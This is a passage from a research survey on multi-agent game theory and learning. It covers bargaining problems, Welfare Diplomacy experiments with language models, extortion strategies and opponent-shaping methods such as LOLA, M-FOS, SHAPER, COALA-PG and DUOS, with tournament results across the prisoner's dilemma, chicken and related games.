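*Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) found a similar advantage for rigidity in the symmetric game. One type of simulated agent had no incentive to change its action even when it earned nothing, and it got its preferred outcome against every learning agent.

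Better design can't remove this trade-off entirely. Suppose A's agent follows a policy that sustains Bach as an equilibrium, where B gets 1 per round. B can't earn more than 1 against that policy by insisting on Stravinsky, or B would do so and Bach would not be an equilibrium. Likewise, if B's agent sustains Stravinsky as an equilibrium, where A gets 2, A can't earn more than 2 against it by insisting on Bach. When these two agents meet, A therefore gets at most 2 and B at most 1. Either concert would be better for at least one friend and worse for neither. An agent that achieves more in such encounters must reward opponents for being stubborn. Stastny and colleagues make this argument for bargaining problems in general and note that it applies even if the agents can exchange messages first.

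### A shared province in Welfare Diplomacy

Bargaining problems also appear in games with more players and more moves. In the board game Diplomacy, seven European powers use military units to capture supply centres, and only one can win. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changes the scoring so that everyone can do well. Each year a player earns one point for every supply centre it controls and loses one for every unit it keeps. The game ends after a fixed number of years, and each player tries to maximise its own points.

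Mukobi and colleagues analysed a simplified board where each player starts with a home centre and can occupy a neutral one next to it. With at least six players, it can be an equilibrium for everyone to occupy their neutral centre, disband all units in the first winter and rearm only to punish an attacker. They then added a player whose home borders a neutral centre already next to another player's home, so only one of the two can have it. Once all units are disbanded, the player with the contested centre earns two points a year and the other earns one. They prove that both allocations are Pareto-efficient equilibria and that the two players rank them in opposite order.

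The theorem shows that the rules of a richer game can create a bargaining problem, but it doesn't show that they create normative disagreement. The two neighbours in the theorem are interchangeable, so a coin toss would be as natural a solution as in the symmetric concert game. On the real map the powers have different positions, so a coin toss may be less obvious. Mukobi and colleagues conjecture that bargaining problems are likely there too, for example over Serbia, Romania, Bulgaria and Greece.

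Mukobi and colleagues also had language models play the full game, with five runs per condition. GPT-4 did best in self-play, mostly because all sides disarmed. But a single exploiter could gain at the others' expense by waiting for them to disarm and then attacking. The models often failed to defend themselves and kept attributing peaceful motives to the attacker. Like the flexible agents, they were vulnerable because they readily accommodated others, including an aggressor.

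### Can the players agree on a procedure?

Most of the failures in cross-play would disappear if all principals trained their agents on one welfare function, but they would have to agree on which one. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both looked for a rule that people would accept from an impartial standpoint. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) recounts that Harsanyi arrived at the utilitarian rule and Rawls at maximising the position of the worst off. Formal criteria don't settle the matter either. The Nash solution can leave a player with less when there is more to share, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can change when an option that nobody would have chosen is removed.

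In practice, agents do not always act impartially, even though the welfare functions all require it. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) reports that in mixed groups, players presented as AI earned about 18% less per round than players presented as human. A given player presented as AI was also less likely to be included in the final deal (83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2% for one presented as human).

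A simple norm like "split everything equally" is easy to agree on but can be wasteful when needs differ. When language models negotiated over a shared resource in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), both agents asked for the same amount in 12.5% of rounds. Nearly half of these rounds had suboptimal outcomes because the agents' projects needed different things. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that language models treated each other as equals while their valuations were close, but switched abruptly to selfish play when the gap became large.

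A convention can also prevent miscoordination without being fair. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), eleven of twelve pairings of language models settled mostly or entirely on the outcome that favoured the player in seat A, whichever model sat there. That outcome was also listed first, which may be why the models chose it. Principals who know about such a convention will compete for seat A.

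Agents that agree on a norm may still not know each other's rewards. Stastny and colleagues assume that they do. If A doesn't know B's rewards, B can claim to value both concerts ten times as much as it really does, which changes the utilitarian choice from Bach to Stravinsky. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that agents who are unsure of each other's preferences must weigh better terms against the risk of refusal, and sometimes make incompatible demands. These failures come from incentives, so more capable agents may not avoid them.

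Random devices resolve disagreements about fairness better in symmetric games than in asymmetric ones. In the asymmetric concert game, a fair coin gives the friends 3 and 1.5 on average, which is the Nash choice. But a utilitarian would want the coin to always land on Bach, and an egalitarian would want it to always land on Stravinsky, so they would disagree about the odds too. Random arbitration can also unsettle an existing agreement. *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017) shows that neither the Nash nor the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is stable when players can refer the decision to a third party who decides at random.

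Players could instead negotiate about the norm before they play, which economists call meta-bargaining. Each player submits a bargaining solution, and a mechanism turns the two submissions into an outcome. The choice of mechanism can decide which solution wins, so players who understand this will argue about the mechanism instead. *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (Trockel, 2002) presents a mechanism that supports the Nash solution. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* (Naeve-Steinweg, 1997) presents one in which submitting the egalitarian solution is the only equilibrium.

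Gradual compromise can also favour one side. Anbarci and Yi (1992), in *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, proposed a procedure that improves the disagreement point step by step until it reaches an efficient outcome. Suppose that each step guarantees both friends the lower of the two amounts proposed for them. The utilitarian proposal is (4, 1) and the egalitarian one is (2, 2), so the first guarantee is (2, 1). The egalitarian rule then equalises gains over that guarantee and proposes about (2.67, 1.67), while the utilitarian proposal stays the same. The next guarantee is (2.67, 1). Further steps move the egalitarian proposal closer to (4, 1), because only the egalitarian rule responds to the guarantee.

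Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to deliberate together about principles of fairness. Early evidence from language models is mixed. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) trained models to negotiate between opposed value systems, and even a pair that disagreed about order and randomness reached agreement 82.5% of the time. But in *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), GPT-4o coordinated worse with communication than without it in a repeated concert-type game.

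Agents may also reach agreements that are less efficient or fair than they could have been. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested models on 160 negotiation tasks and found that they reached agreement easily, but only 8.5% of Claude's results and 8.1% of GPT-5.4's were both efficient and fair by the paper's measure. Discussion can also change the norm that agents apply. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), groups of identical models made more utilitarian moral judgements after deliberating than the same models made alone. A principal with egalitarian views would have reason to object to such deliberation.

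Players who disagree about which procedure is best can still agree to use one, even if it is neither player's first choice. In the concert game, any coin, however biased, gives both friends more than sitting alone. But a principal who expects the other side to accept anything has a reason to hold out for a favourable procedure, so rigidity is again an advantage. If the principals settle on a fallback before deployment, they can at least have this argument while their agents can still be changed.

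## When does shaping end in cooperation, and when in exploitation?

In bargaining games, when one agent is rigid and the other adapts, the rigid agent gets better terms. The same can happen in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, even though nobody disputes which outcome is fair there. One player can make cooperation the opponent's best reply and still keep most of the gain, a strategy game theorists call extortion. Agents that learn to shape their opponents often discover extortion by themselves. Whether they also learn to cooperate depends largely on the opponents they meet in training.

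### A strategy that keeps the larger share

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player can extort with a fixed strategy that remembers only the last round. With Hutter's payoffs, one such strategy is very simple: A cooperates 60% of the time after B has cooperated, and never after B has defected. If B cooperates in a share q of all rounds, A cooperates in a share 0.6q. In the long run, their average gains over mutual defection, which pays 10, are

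A: 30q − 10 × 0.6q = 24q

B: 30 × 0.6q − 10q = 8q.

If B always defects, both players get 10. Whatever else B does, A's gain above 10 is three times B's. If B always cooperates, A gets 34 and B gets 18, so B does best by always cooperating, even though mutual cooperation would have given each of them 30.

Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family. It returns cooperation every time, and both players gain 20q. A can demand more by returning cooperation less often, but if A returns it only 1/3 of the time, B gains nothing and has no reason to cooperate.

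Press and Dyson give an example with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 for R, S, T and P. The extorter cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after it cooperated and its opponent defected, 7/26 after it defected and its opponent cooperated, and 0 after mutual defection. Against an opponent that always cooperates, it earns 3.73 and the opponent earns 1.91. They also simulated opponents that changed their strategy in small steps to raise their own score against an extorter that demanded five times the opponent's gain. Every simulated opponent eventually gave the extorter its maximum score.

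An opponent who thinks the extorter might back down has a reason to refuse, a situation Press and Dyson compare to the ultimatum game. Extortion also fails when both players use it. If each player's strategy guarantees it three times the other's gain, both gains must be zero, so two fixed extorters end up defecting forever. The word "dominate" in Press and Dyson's title also doesn't mean that extorters win tournaments. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that did well across diverse settings.

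### Learning to shape by trial and error

LOLA works out how its own policy affects the opponent's next learning step by differentiating through that step. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, which instead learns from experience how to influence the opponent, without needing to know how the opponent learns. M-FOS plays a "meta-game" in which each move is the choice of a policy for a whole episode of the underlying game. After each episode, the opponent updates its policy in its own way, and M-FOS chooses its policy for the next. Its score is the total over all episodes, so it can learn to give up reward early if this makes the opponent more useful later.

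Lu and colleagues used the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs as Foerster and colleagues, with −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. The average scores over 100 updates were:

| M-FOS agent plays against | M-FOS agent | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| LOLA agent | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| Another M-FOS agent | −1.01 | −1.01 |

The naive learner did worse than if it had always defected. The M-FOS agent played tit-for-tat until the naive learner had become cooperative, then switched back and forth between extortion and plain defection, and the naive learner's small steps always lagged behind. Against an opponent that could see the next policy and choose its best reply, the M-FOS agent settled on something close to one of Press and Dyson's extortion strategies and averaged −0.71. (The result against LOLA is less solid. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with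 two different algorithms and reported the better score, and with the other algorithm the two agents drew.)

Pairs of M-FOS agents mostly learned tit-for-tat. Lu and colleagues first trained them against naive learners, then gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents, because learning is unstable and depends heavily on the starting point when agents learn independently from the start.

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) simplified M-FOS, which needs one network to make choices between episodes and another to play. SHAPER uses a single network with a memory that it keeps while the opponent updates and clears only when the opponent's whole learning run ends. The network can therefore respond both to the opponent's last move and to how the opponent has changed over many episodes. Khan and colleagues trained it with evolution strategies,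 which try random variations of the parameters and move towards those that score better. In the Coin Game, SHAPER agents scored 4.63 per episode against naive learners, which scored −3.35.

*Multi-Agent Cooperation Through Learning-Aware Policy Gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) shows how to train such a network with ordinary reinforcement learning. This is difficult because naive learners usually update from a batch of games played in parallel, say 16. One action in one game has a small effect on the opponent's update, but that update changes how the opponent plays in all 16 next games. The paper's rule, COALA-PG, therefore credits the action with 1/16 of the remaining reward in its own game plus the average later reward across all 16. The M-FOS rule leaves out the factor of 1/16, so the current game counts 16 times too much and the benefit of shaping gets lost.

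This made a large difference in their tests on the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Agents trained with COALA-PG first got naive learners to cooperate, then exploited them towards the end, whereas agents trained with the M-FOS rule defected from the beginning and earned less.

None of these methods needs to differentiate through the opponent's update. SHAPER and COALA-PG also don't need access to the opponent's parameters, although M-FOS uses them in the matrix games. But all three need many complete learning runs to train on, so a designer must have training opponents that learn roughly as the real ones will.

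### How two extorters can end up cooperating

If shaping leads to extortion, and two fixed extorters get nothing from each other, it is surprising that agents that shape each other ever cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues explain this cooperation in three steps, using an iterated prisoner's dilemma in which they could compute all gradients exactly.

1. Against a naive learner, an agent that accounts for the opponent's learning finds an extortion strategy, even if it starts out always defecting.
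2. When two such extorters train against each other, both become cooperative.
3. Agents that meet both naive learners and each other during training learn to cooperate with each other, without a separate extortion phase.

The second step works because an extorter still rewards cooperation, though not generously. Suppose A and B both cooperate 65% of the time after the other cooperates and 5% of the time after the other defects. With Hutter's payoffs, they cooperate in only 12.5% of rounds and earn 12.5 each. But the difference between 65% and 5% is well above 1/3, so each would gain by cooperating more. If both follow their naive slopes in small steps, they end up always cooperating after the other cooperates and about 35% of the time after the other defects, and each earns 30.

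Greedier extorters don't get that far. If they return cooperation 45% of the time instead of 65%, they start to cooperate more, but mostly by forgiving defections, which makes them less responsive. Their cooperation stops rising when each cooperates in about a fifth of rounds, because the difference between their probabilities of cooperating after cooperation and after defection has then fallen to 1/3. Two agents that always defect never start cooperating.

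Naive learners give an agent a reason to make its cooperation conditional, and other extorters give it a reason to cooperate more. In Meulemans and colleagues' experiments, groups without naive learners could not escape mutual defection. In mixed groups, mutual defection was not an equilibrium, because an agent could do better by starting to reward naive learners for cooperating. Strict tit-for-tat was not an equilibrium either. Agents departed from it slightly to shape naive learners faster, but still cooperated fully with each other.

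Neural networks trained with COALA-PG also cooperated with each other and extorted naive learners when three in four of their opponents were naive, although nobody told them which opponents those were. With the M-FOS rule, the whole group ended up defecting.

Meulemans and colleagues apply this account to LOLA too. A LOLA agent simulates a naive learner that starts with the real opponent's parameters. After a few simulated steps, this learner still behaves much like the real opponent, which is itself an extorter, so the LOLA agent has both reasons. After 20 steps, the simulated learner has moved far from the real opponent, and only the incentive to extort remains. In their tests, pairs with a short look-ahead cooperated, while pairs with a 20-step look-ahead earned little. A new naive learner trained against one of the 20-step agents was successfully extorted, so these agents had not simply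 learned to defect. Adding more of the ordinary naive slope to the update improved the pairs' results.

### Cooperation with opponents that never visibly learn

In all these methods, the agent watches its opponent learn over many episodes. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) found that this is unnecessary if agents can adapt within a single episode. The agents in the study are networks that can change their behaviour in response to the history of the current game without changing their parameters, which is called in-context learning.

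Each episode was an iterated prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. In each round, an agent scored 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for defecting alone and −1 for cooperating alone. An agent played half of its episodes against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy, which cooperated with randomly chosen probabilities that depended only on the previous round. Agents had to work out from the opponent's moves what kind of opponent they faced.

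Weis and colleagues tested A2C and Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI). A2C is a standard learning algorithm in which each agent maximises its own reward and treats the others as part of the environment. PPI trains a network to predict the next moves and rewards. Before each move, it simulates 15 rounds ahead and shifts its choice towards the action with the better forecast. With both algorithms, agents learned to cooperate with each other across 10 random seeds.

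They then changed the training in two ways. In one version, agents received information about the opponent at the start of each episode. In the other, they played only against another learning agent. Both changes led to mutual defection. (For PPI, removing the fixed strategies also meant replacing the games used for pretraining with purely random moves, so this comparison changes two things at once.)

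To find out why, Weis and colleagues built up the mixed training in stages:

| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| An agent plays only fixed random strategies | It learns to identify the opponent and find the best reply within an episode |
| A new agent plays only a frozen copy of that agent | The new agent learns to extort it |
| Two of these extorters play each other | Both become more cooperative, within episodes and over training |

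An agent that adapts within an episode thus takes the place of the naive learner. In the mixed training, every agent can extort others and is adaptable enough for others to extort it. Early in training, agents tried to extort each other at the start of an episode and then cooperated more as it went on.

The last stage is the least reliable. With A2C, some pairs of extorters moved towards cooperation and later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random seed. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The agents in the full mixed training reached cooperation with A2C, so continued play against fixed strategies may help prevent such a collapse.

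### Why more information led to defection

Agents in Hutter's experiments cooperated because they could predict each other, but in Weis and colleagues' experiments, telling agents about their opponent destroyed cooperation. These results are consistent when we consider what the agents learned from the information.

Weis and colleagues' agents received the full strategy of a fixed opponent, but for a learning opponent they received only a label identifying it as a learner, with no information about what it would do.

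The label split the training into two problems. Against a fixed strategy, the agent could look up the best reply without adapting to the opponent's moves. Against a learner, it was in the same position as an agent trained only against learners, and those agents defect. Without the label, the agent needed one way of playing that worked against both, so the adaptability it had learned from fixed strategies carried over to other learners.

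In both cases, cooperation pays only if the opponent responds to it strongly enough. The threshold is 1/2 with Weis and colleagues' payoffs and 1/3 with Hutter's. Hutter's agents could respond by predicting decisions. Agents that must infer their opponent from its moves also respond to it, because its moves affect what they infer. The label removes the need for inference but doesn't give agents another way to respond. Weis and colleagues did not test agents that can see another learner's full policy, so their result doesn't show that transparency in Hutter's sense would be harmful.

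### Would the same pressure work in chicken?

Weis and colleagues tested only the iterated prisoner's dilemma, and Meulemans and colleagues added one small game about keeping a river clean. Whether mutual extortion leads to cooperation in other games depends on what an agent learns from easily influenced opponents. In the stag hunt, shaping favours hunting stag, so two agents that have learned to shape easily influenced opponents will hunt stag together.

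In chicken, shaping favours going straight. An extorter in the prisoner's dilemma has to return some cooperation, but a naive learner in chicken will swerve for an opponent that never does. The shaping agent therefore doesn't need to condition its behaviour on the learner's, and two agents that have learned to go straight will crash when they play each other.

Each of them would then gain by swerving for the other, which might seem to solve the problem. But in a mixed group, an agent that can't tell its opponents apart has to weigh this gain against what it earns from naive learners. The following argument is an inference from Hutter's payoffs, not an experimental result. It ignores the time that naive learners need to adapt and assumes that all the other shaping agents always go straight:

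| The agent's policy | Against a naive learner | Against another shaping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Always go straight | 40 | −30 |
| Always swerve | 0 | 0 |

Going straight has the higher average if naive learners make up more than 3/7 of an agent's opponents. If they make up three-quarters, as in the COALA-PG experiments, an agent that always goes straight averages 22.5, even though it crashes against agents like itself. The mixture that produces cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma could therefore keep agents crashing in chicken. Labels might help, since an agent that recognised naive learners could go straight against them and still swerve for others. Agents with memory might also find better policies than these two, such as going straight at first and swerving if the opponent doesn't give way.

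Lu and colleagues tested M-FOS in chicken with Willi and colleagues' payoffs, where a crash costs each driver 100 and a driver who swerves alone loses 1 to the other. Against naive learners, M-FOS agents averaged 0.97 and their opponents −1.03, so the M-FOS agents learned to go straight. Pairs of M-FOS agents averaged −0.01, which means that they crashed about once in 10,000 rounds. In the other rounds, the pair would average 0 whether both swerved or only one did, so the result doesn't show that both swerved.

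By the same calculation as above, going straight would be better than swerving here only if more than 98% of opponents were naive learners, and by the end of M-FOS training none are. LOLA agents, in contrast, always treat their opponent as a naive learner. Pairs of them averaged −85.96 in Lu and colleagues' tests, so they crashed in about 86% of rounds. Willi and colleagues found that exact LOLA agents swerved in a game with the same payoffs, so the outcome probably also depends on settings such as the learning rate.

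When an M-FOS agent met a LOLA agent, which one gave way depended on timing. The M-FOS agent had to start from a random policy, while the LOLA agent made one update, then went straight and won by 0.87 to −0.94. When Lu and colleagues let the M-FOS agent choose its opening policy too, it won by 0.5 to −1.5.

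## Does cooperation survive unfamiliar opponents and competing designers?

Most of the cooperation described so far arose in self-play, between copies of one agent or between agents that had trained together. Deployed agents would also meet opponents built by other designers, who may have chosen a different method, different settings or a different idea of a good outcome. A high score in self-play is weak evidence of how well an agent would do against these opponents.

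Self-play can't distinguish a robust cooperator from an exploitable one. With Hutter's payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that always cooperates earns 30 with its copy and 0 against a defector. Copies also share any arbitrary choices they made in training, such as which concert to attend, whereas agents from separate runs may have chosen differently. Cross-play between separately trained agents exposes these differences, as Stastny and colleagues found in their bargaining games.

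Tests against other algorithms are more informative, but how much more depends on which algorithms take part. Foerster and colleagues ran an early tournament in which LOLA met four older learning algorithms, with 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds per pair. LOLA had the highest average return in the iterated prisoner's dilemma but finished near the middle in matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. But none of the older algorithms tries to shape its opponent.

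### DUOS: learning the update rule itself

A 2026 preprint by Lee and colleagues reports a tougher tournament, in which several shaping methods played against each other. It also introduces DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping), which learns its update rule from experience instead of using a hand-derived rule like LOLA's. DUOS keeps this rule in a separate network from the policy.

A DUOS agent plays a match of 20 rounds with a fixed policy, which has one probability of cooperating on the opening move and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. After the match, the rule network takes as input how often each of these five situations came up, how often the opponent then cooperated, and the agent's own probability of cooperating and average reward in that situation. It also takes in the agent's own payoff matrix and keeps a memory of earlier matches. It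 then outputs a change between −1 and 1 to the parameter behind each probability, so a single update can raise a probability of 50% to at most 73%. The agent has no access to its opponent's parameters, payoffs or learning rule.

The rule comes from an earlier phase called meta-training. Each "lifetime" starts from a random policy and runs for 100 matches. Lee and colleagues gave 40% of the weight to lifetimes against a copy, 40% to naive learners, and 10% each to opponents that almost always cooperate and opponents that almost always defect. They added random noise to the rule's outputs and reinforced the changes that led to more reward later in the lifetime. Unlike LOLA, this method doesn't differentiate through the opponent's learning. After meta-training the rule stays fixed, and only the policy changes.

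When two copies of DUOS met in meta-training, each received credit for the average of their payoffs. This average is a fair measure of what a rule earns against itself in a symmetric game, but it also gave DUOS a direct incentive to cooperate with copies, because neither copy could gain at the other's expense.

Lee and colleagues then tried to make the rule harder to exploit. They froze it, trained a new opponent to earn as much as possible against it, added that exploiter to the training opponents and resumed training. They did this six times. The exploiters had an advantage over DUOS because they could see its current policy and choose their own after each update.

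### What each entrant knew

The tournament covered the iterated prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies, chicken, the stag hunt and the Coin Game, in which agents can harm each other by taking coins of the other's colour. In the first four games, a lifetime lasted 50 matches of 20 rounds. The entrants had very different information about their opponents:

| Entrant | Information about the opponent in the matrix games |
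|---|---|
| DUOS | its actions in the last match |
| SHAPER, COALA-PG | its actions in every round so far |
| M-FOS | its policy in the last match |
| M-FOS-H (a version of M-FOS without access to policies) | its actions in the last match |
| LOLA and POLA with a fitted model | its actions in the last match and its payoffs; both assume that it is a naive learner |
| Naive learner | its policy in the last match |
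| Reciprocator | its policy, its payoffs and 2,048 practice matches before each update |

Earlier sections covered every method here except Reciprocator, which learns from an extra reward tied to its opponent's returns. Not every method played every game.

The next table gives the average rewards per round when DUOS played against other methods, with DUOS's reward first. Mutual cooperation pays each player 3 in the prisoner's dilemma, 3 in chicken and 4 in the stag hunt. For chicken and the stag hunt, Lee and colleagues reused the rule that DUOS had learned in the prisoner's dilemma, without further meta-training, which is called zero-shot transfer.

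| DUOS against | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 2.93 each | 2.92 each | 3.79 each |
| Naive learner | 3.96, 0.90 | 3.51, 1.74 | 3.36, 2.49 |
| LOLA (fitted model) | 2.58, 2.76 | 2.44, 2.54 | 3.56, 3.47 |
| Reciprocator | 2.53, 1.82 | 2.48, 1.83 | 2.81, 2.06 |
| M-FOS | 1.73, 2.00 | 0.11, 0.30 | 3.71, 3.57 |
| SHAPER | 1.93, 2.13 | 0.07, 0.27 | 3.46, 3.34 |
| POLA (fitted model) | 1.28, 1.48 | 0.51, 0.73 | 3.63, 3.57 |

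### In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation stays mostly within the family

At first, DUOS and the naive learner each cooperated in about half of the rounds. By the last match, the naive learner cooperated 92.9% of the time and DUOS only 16.4%. When Lee and colleagues replayed the lifetimes with DUOS's final policy in place from the first match, the naive learner cooperated only 14.1% of the time. DUOS had therefore led the naive learner to cooperate by changing its own policy over the matches.

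Two copies of DUOS cooperated in 93.4% of all rounds and in 99.8% towards the end. DUOS agents from different training runs did about as well together.

DUOS had the highest average score in this game, 2.18 per round, followed by LOLA with 1.96 and SHAPER with 1.94. DUOS earned less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings, but it still ranked first because the score counts only an agent's own reward. An agent that loses narrowly while both cooperate scores higher than one that wins while both defect. Tit-for-tat won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments in the same way, without outscoring any opponent it played.

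The scores are still low for a game in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3. Without the naive learner, DUOS averages 1.93, still the highest of any method. M-FOS and SHAPER scored 1.42 and 1.35 against each other. When Stastny and colleagues paired separately trained agents in the prisoner's dilemma, the agents typically cooperated, but they had all learned by the same method. Cooperation between different shaping methods was much weaker here, even though there is no disagreement about which outcome is best.

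### In chicken, refusing to yield has a price

In this version of chicken, each player gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 4. DUOS ranked third of seven with 1.52 per round, just behind Reciprocator (1.56) and the naive learner (1.53).

M-FOS and SHAPER had the two lowest self-play scores in this game. Lee and colleagues suggest that both learned mainly to exploit because they had trained only against naive learners, which give way. DUOS does not give way, and when it played M-FOS the two together earned 0.41 per round. Any round without a crash gives the pair at least 5, so they must have crashed in more than nine rounds out of ten. The naive learner swerved against M-FOS and earned 0.98, while M-FOS earned 3.91.

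Lee and colleagues also trained a DUOS rule on chicken itself and compared the two rules in a field without SHAPER:

| | Rule from the prisoner's dilemma | Rule trained on chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 1.81 | 2.11 |
| Rank out of six | 1 | 3 |
| DUOS's reward against M-FOS | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| Exploitability | 0.02 | 0.89 |

Exploitability is how much more a newly trained exploiter earns against the agent than a simple reference strategy does, in this case tit-for-tat. The rule trained on chicken yields to an opponent that goes straight. This raises its own score, but it raises M-FOS's average even more, from 1.60 to 2.31, which is why DUOS falls in the ranking. The yielding rule is the better choice for a principal who only wants a high reward against these opponents, but one who expects rivals to choose their agents in response has to consider that yielding makes it profitable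 to deploy an agent like M-FOS.

### The stag hunt, matching pennies and the Coin Game

In the stag hunt, DUOS came fifth of seven with 3.42 per round, although it out-earned every opponent. A player can only out-earn its partner by catching a hare, worth 3, while the partner hunts stag alone and gets nothing. If both had hunted stag, each would have received 4. M-FOS came first with 3.67 because it coordinated on stag more reliably. Most of the gap seems to result from transferring DUOS to a game it was not trained on. With SHAPER excluded, training on the stag hunt raised DUOS's score from 3.42 to 3.67 and its rank from fourth to second.

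DUOS came second to SHAPER in matching pennies, where the exploiter training made its clearest difference:

| | Before exploiter training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitability in matching pennies | 0.376 | 0.144 |
| Opponents that DUOS out-earned in matching pennies | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Exploitability in the prisoner's dilemma | 0.106 | 0.078 |
| Average score in the prisoner's dilemma | 2.16 | 2.18 |

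Both changes in the prisoner's dilemma are within the margin of error. In a zero-sum game, whatever an exploiter gains is DUOS's loss, so every exploiter reveals a weakness. In the prisoner's dilemma, the most profitable reply to an agent that rewards cooperation may simply be to cooperate, and then there is less to learn from it. (The later version also had 1,200 more training steps than the earlier one, so the exploiters may not account for the whole gain in matching pennies.)

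The Coin Game has too many situations for DUOS to update each one separately, so it used a simpler rule that could shrink or reverse an ordinary learning update but not enlarge it. DUOS learned to leave that update almost unchanged and came third of five. Playing each other, copies of DUOS earned about 0.014 points per step, which was close to zero but still the best self-play score among the entrants.

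### How much the ranking depends on the field

Lee and colleagues rescaled the scores in each game so that the best entrant received 1 and the worst 0. DUOS averaged 0.815 over the five games, ahead of SHAPER (0.713), M-FOS (0.614) and the naive learner (0.391). But only these four entered all five games. Adding a single entrant can also change the order. In chicken, DUOS ranked first until SHAPER joined.

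Another difference is that DUOS had trained against copies of itself, while the M-FOS and SHAPER entrants had trained only against naive learners. When Lee and colleagues trained M-FOS partly against other M-FOS agents, as Lu and colleagues had done, it scored slightly higher than DUOS in self-play in the prisoner's dilemma. DUOS's first place in self-play is therefore partly due to its training against copies of itself.

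Before the tournament, Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce each method's published results. They excluded two recent methods, Advantage Alignment and LOQA, that failed this check. Advantage Alignment failed in all six runs. LOQA passed in one of three runs with the settings from its paper and in none of three runs with the settings from its released code. Reciprocator worked with its released code but not with the formula in its paper.

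COALA-PG has no released code, so Lee and colleagues rebuilt it. Their version learned to shape naive learners, but it did not reproduce the training in mixed groups that had led to cooperation in Meulemans and colleagues' experiments. They entered it only in the prisoner's dilemma, where it came last with a score of 1.54. That ranking is little evidence about mixed training, because the version they entered had trained only on naive learners. Such failures to reproduce a result may be due to the reimplementation rather than the original result, but they leave some published evidence for cooperation without an independent check.

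### Choosing an algorithm is also a game

Competing designers who know how different algorithms fare against each other can each choose one strategically. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma that Foerster and colleagues tested, a designer does better with LOLA than with a naive learner, whichever of the two the rival uses. Second-order LOLA does worse against LOLA than LOLA does, so when both designers use LOLA, neither has a reason to switch to a naive learner or to second-order LOLA.

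But Foerster and colleagues warned that an opponent that searches more widely than a gradient learner might still exploit LOLA. In Lu and colleagues' later tests, M-FOS earned −0.73 against LOLA, more than the −1.04 that a second LOLA agent would have earned. So a choice that is stable among three algorithms may stop being stable when someone invents a fourth.

In the tandem game, two cyclists facing opposite directions both want to pedal forwards. Hutter paired LOLA and SOS agents in this game in 100 runs. Two SOS agents earned more than two LOLA agents, but an agent did better using LOLA against either opponent, so choosing between the algorithms is itself a prisoner's dilemma. Hutter expects that principals who can't coordinate will both choose LOLA and do worse than if both had chosen SOS.

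Principals also choose settings. In Hutter's experiments with transparent agents, each principal picks an opponent learning rate η and receives what its agent earns in a single game after 1,000 learning steps. With LOLA agents, a principal's average payoffs were:

| Principal's η | Rival's η | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 28.80 | 22.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 29.37 | 33.00 |
| 1 | 3 | 29.55 | 9.80 |
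| 3 | 3 | 29.79 | 21.17 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, η = 3 is a best reply to itself, and two principals who choose it get nearly the full 30. Even a principal who chooses η = 1 loses almost nothing. So although both sides should defect when they play the game themselves, both principals can safely choose a cooperative agent to play it for them.

In chicken, η = 3 is also the best choice, but here its advantage comes from the other agent giving way. It earns 33.00 against η = 1 and only 21.17 against itself. Agreeing to use η = 1 would not help much, since two η = 1 agents earn about as much as two η = 3 agents. Hutter also tried η = 10 and 30, and no pair of LOLA agents earned more than 45 in total, while two drivers who both swerve would earn 60. The principals therefore can't solve the problem by agreeing on one of these settings.

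The DUOS tournament can also be read as a game between principals, although Lee and colleagues did not analyse it that way. In chicken, no entrant earned more against DUOS than DUOS itself did (2.92), so two principals who both deploy DUOS have no reason to switch to another entrant. But SHAPER paired with the naive learner is also an equilibrium, because SHAPER's 3.92 was the highest reward against the naive learner and the naive learner's 0.98 was the highest against SHAPER. Each principal would prefer to be the one who deploys SHAPER in that pair, so the principals face the same conflict as the drivers in chicken.

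The cooperative pair is stable because DUOS does not yield. Two copies of the rule trained on chicken earn 2.90 each, but M-FOS earns about 3.87 against that rule, so either principal would gain by switching to M-FOS.

### Learning equilibrium as a standard

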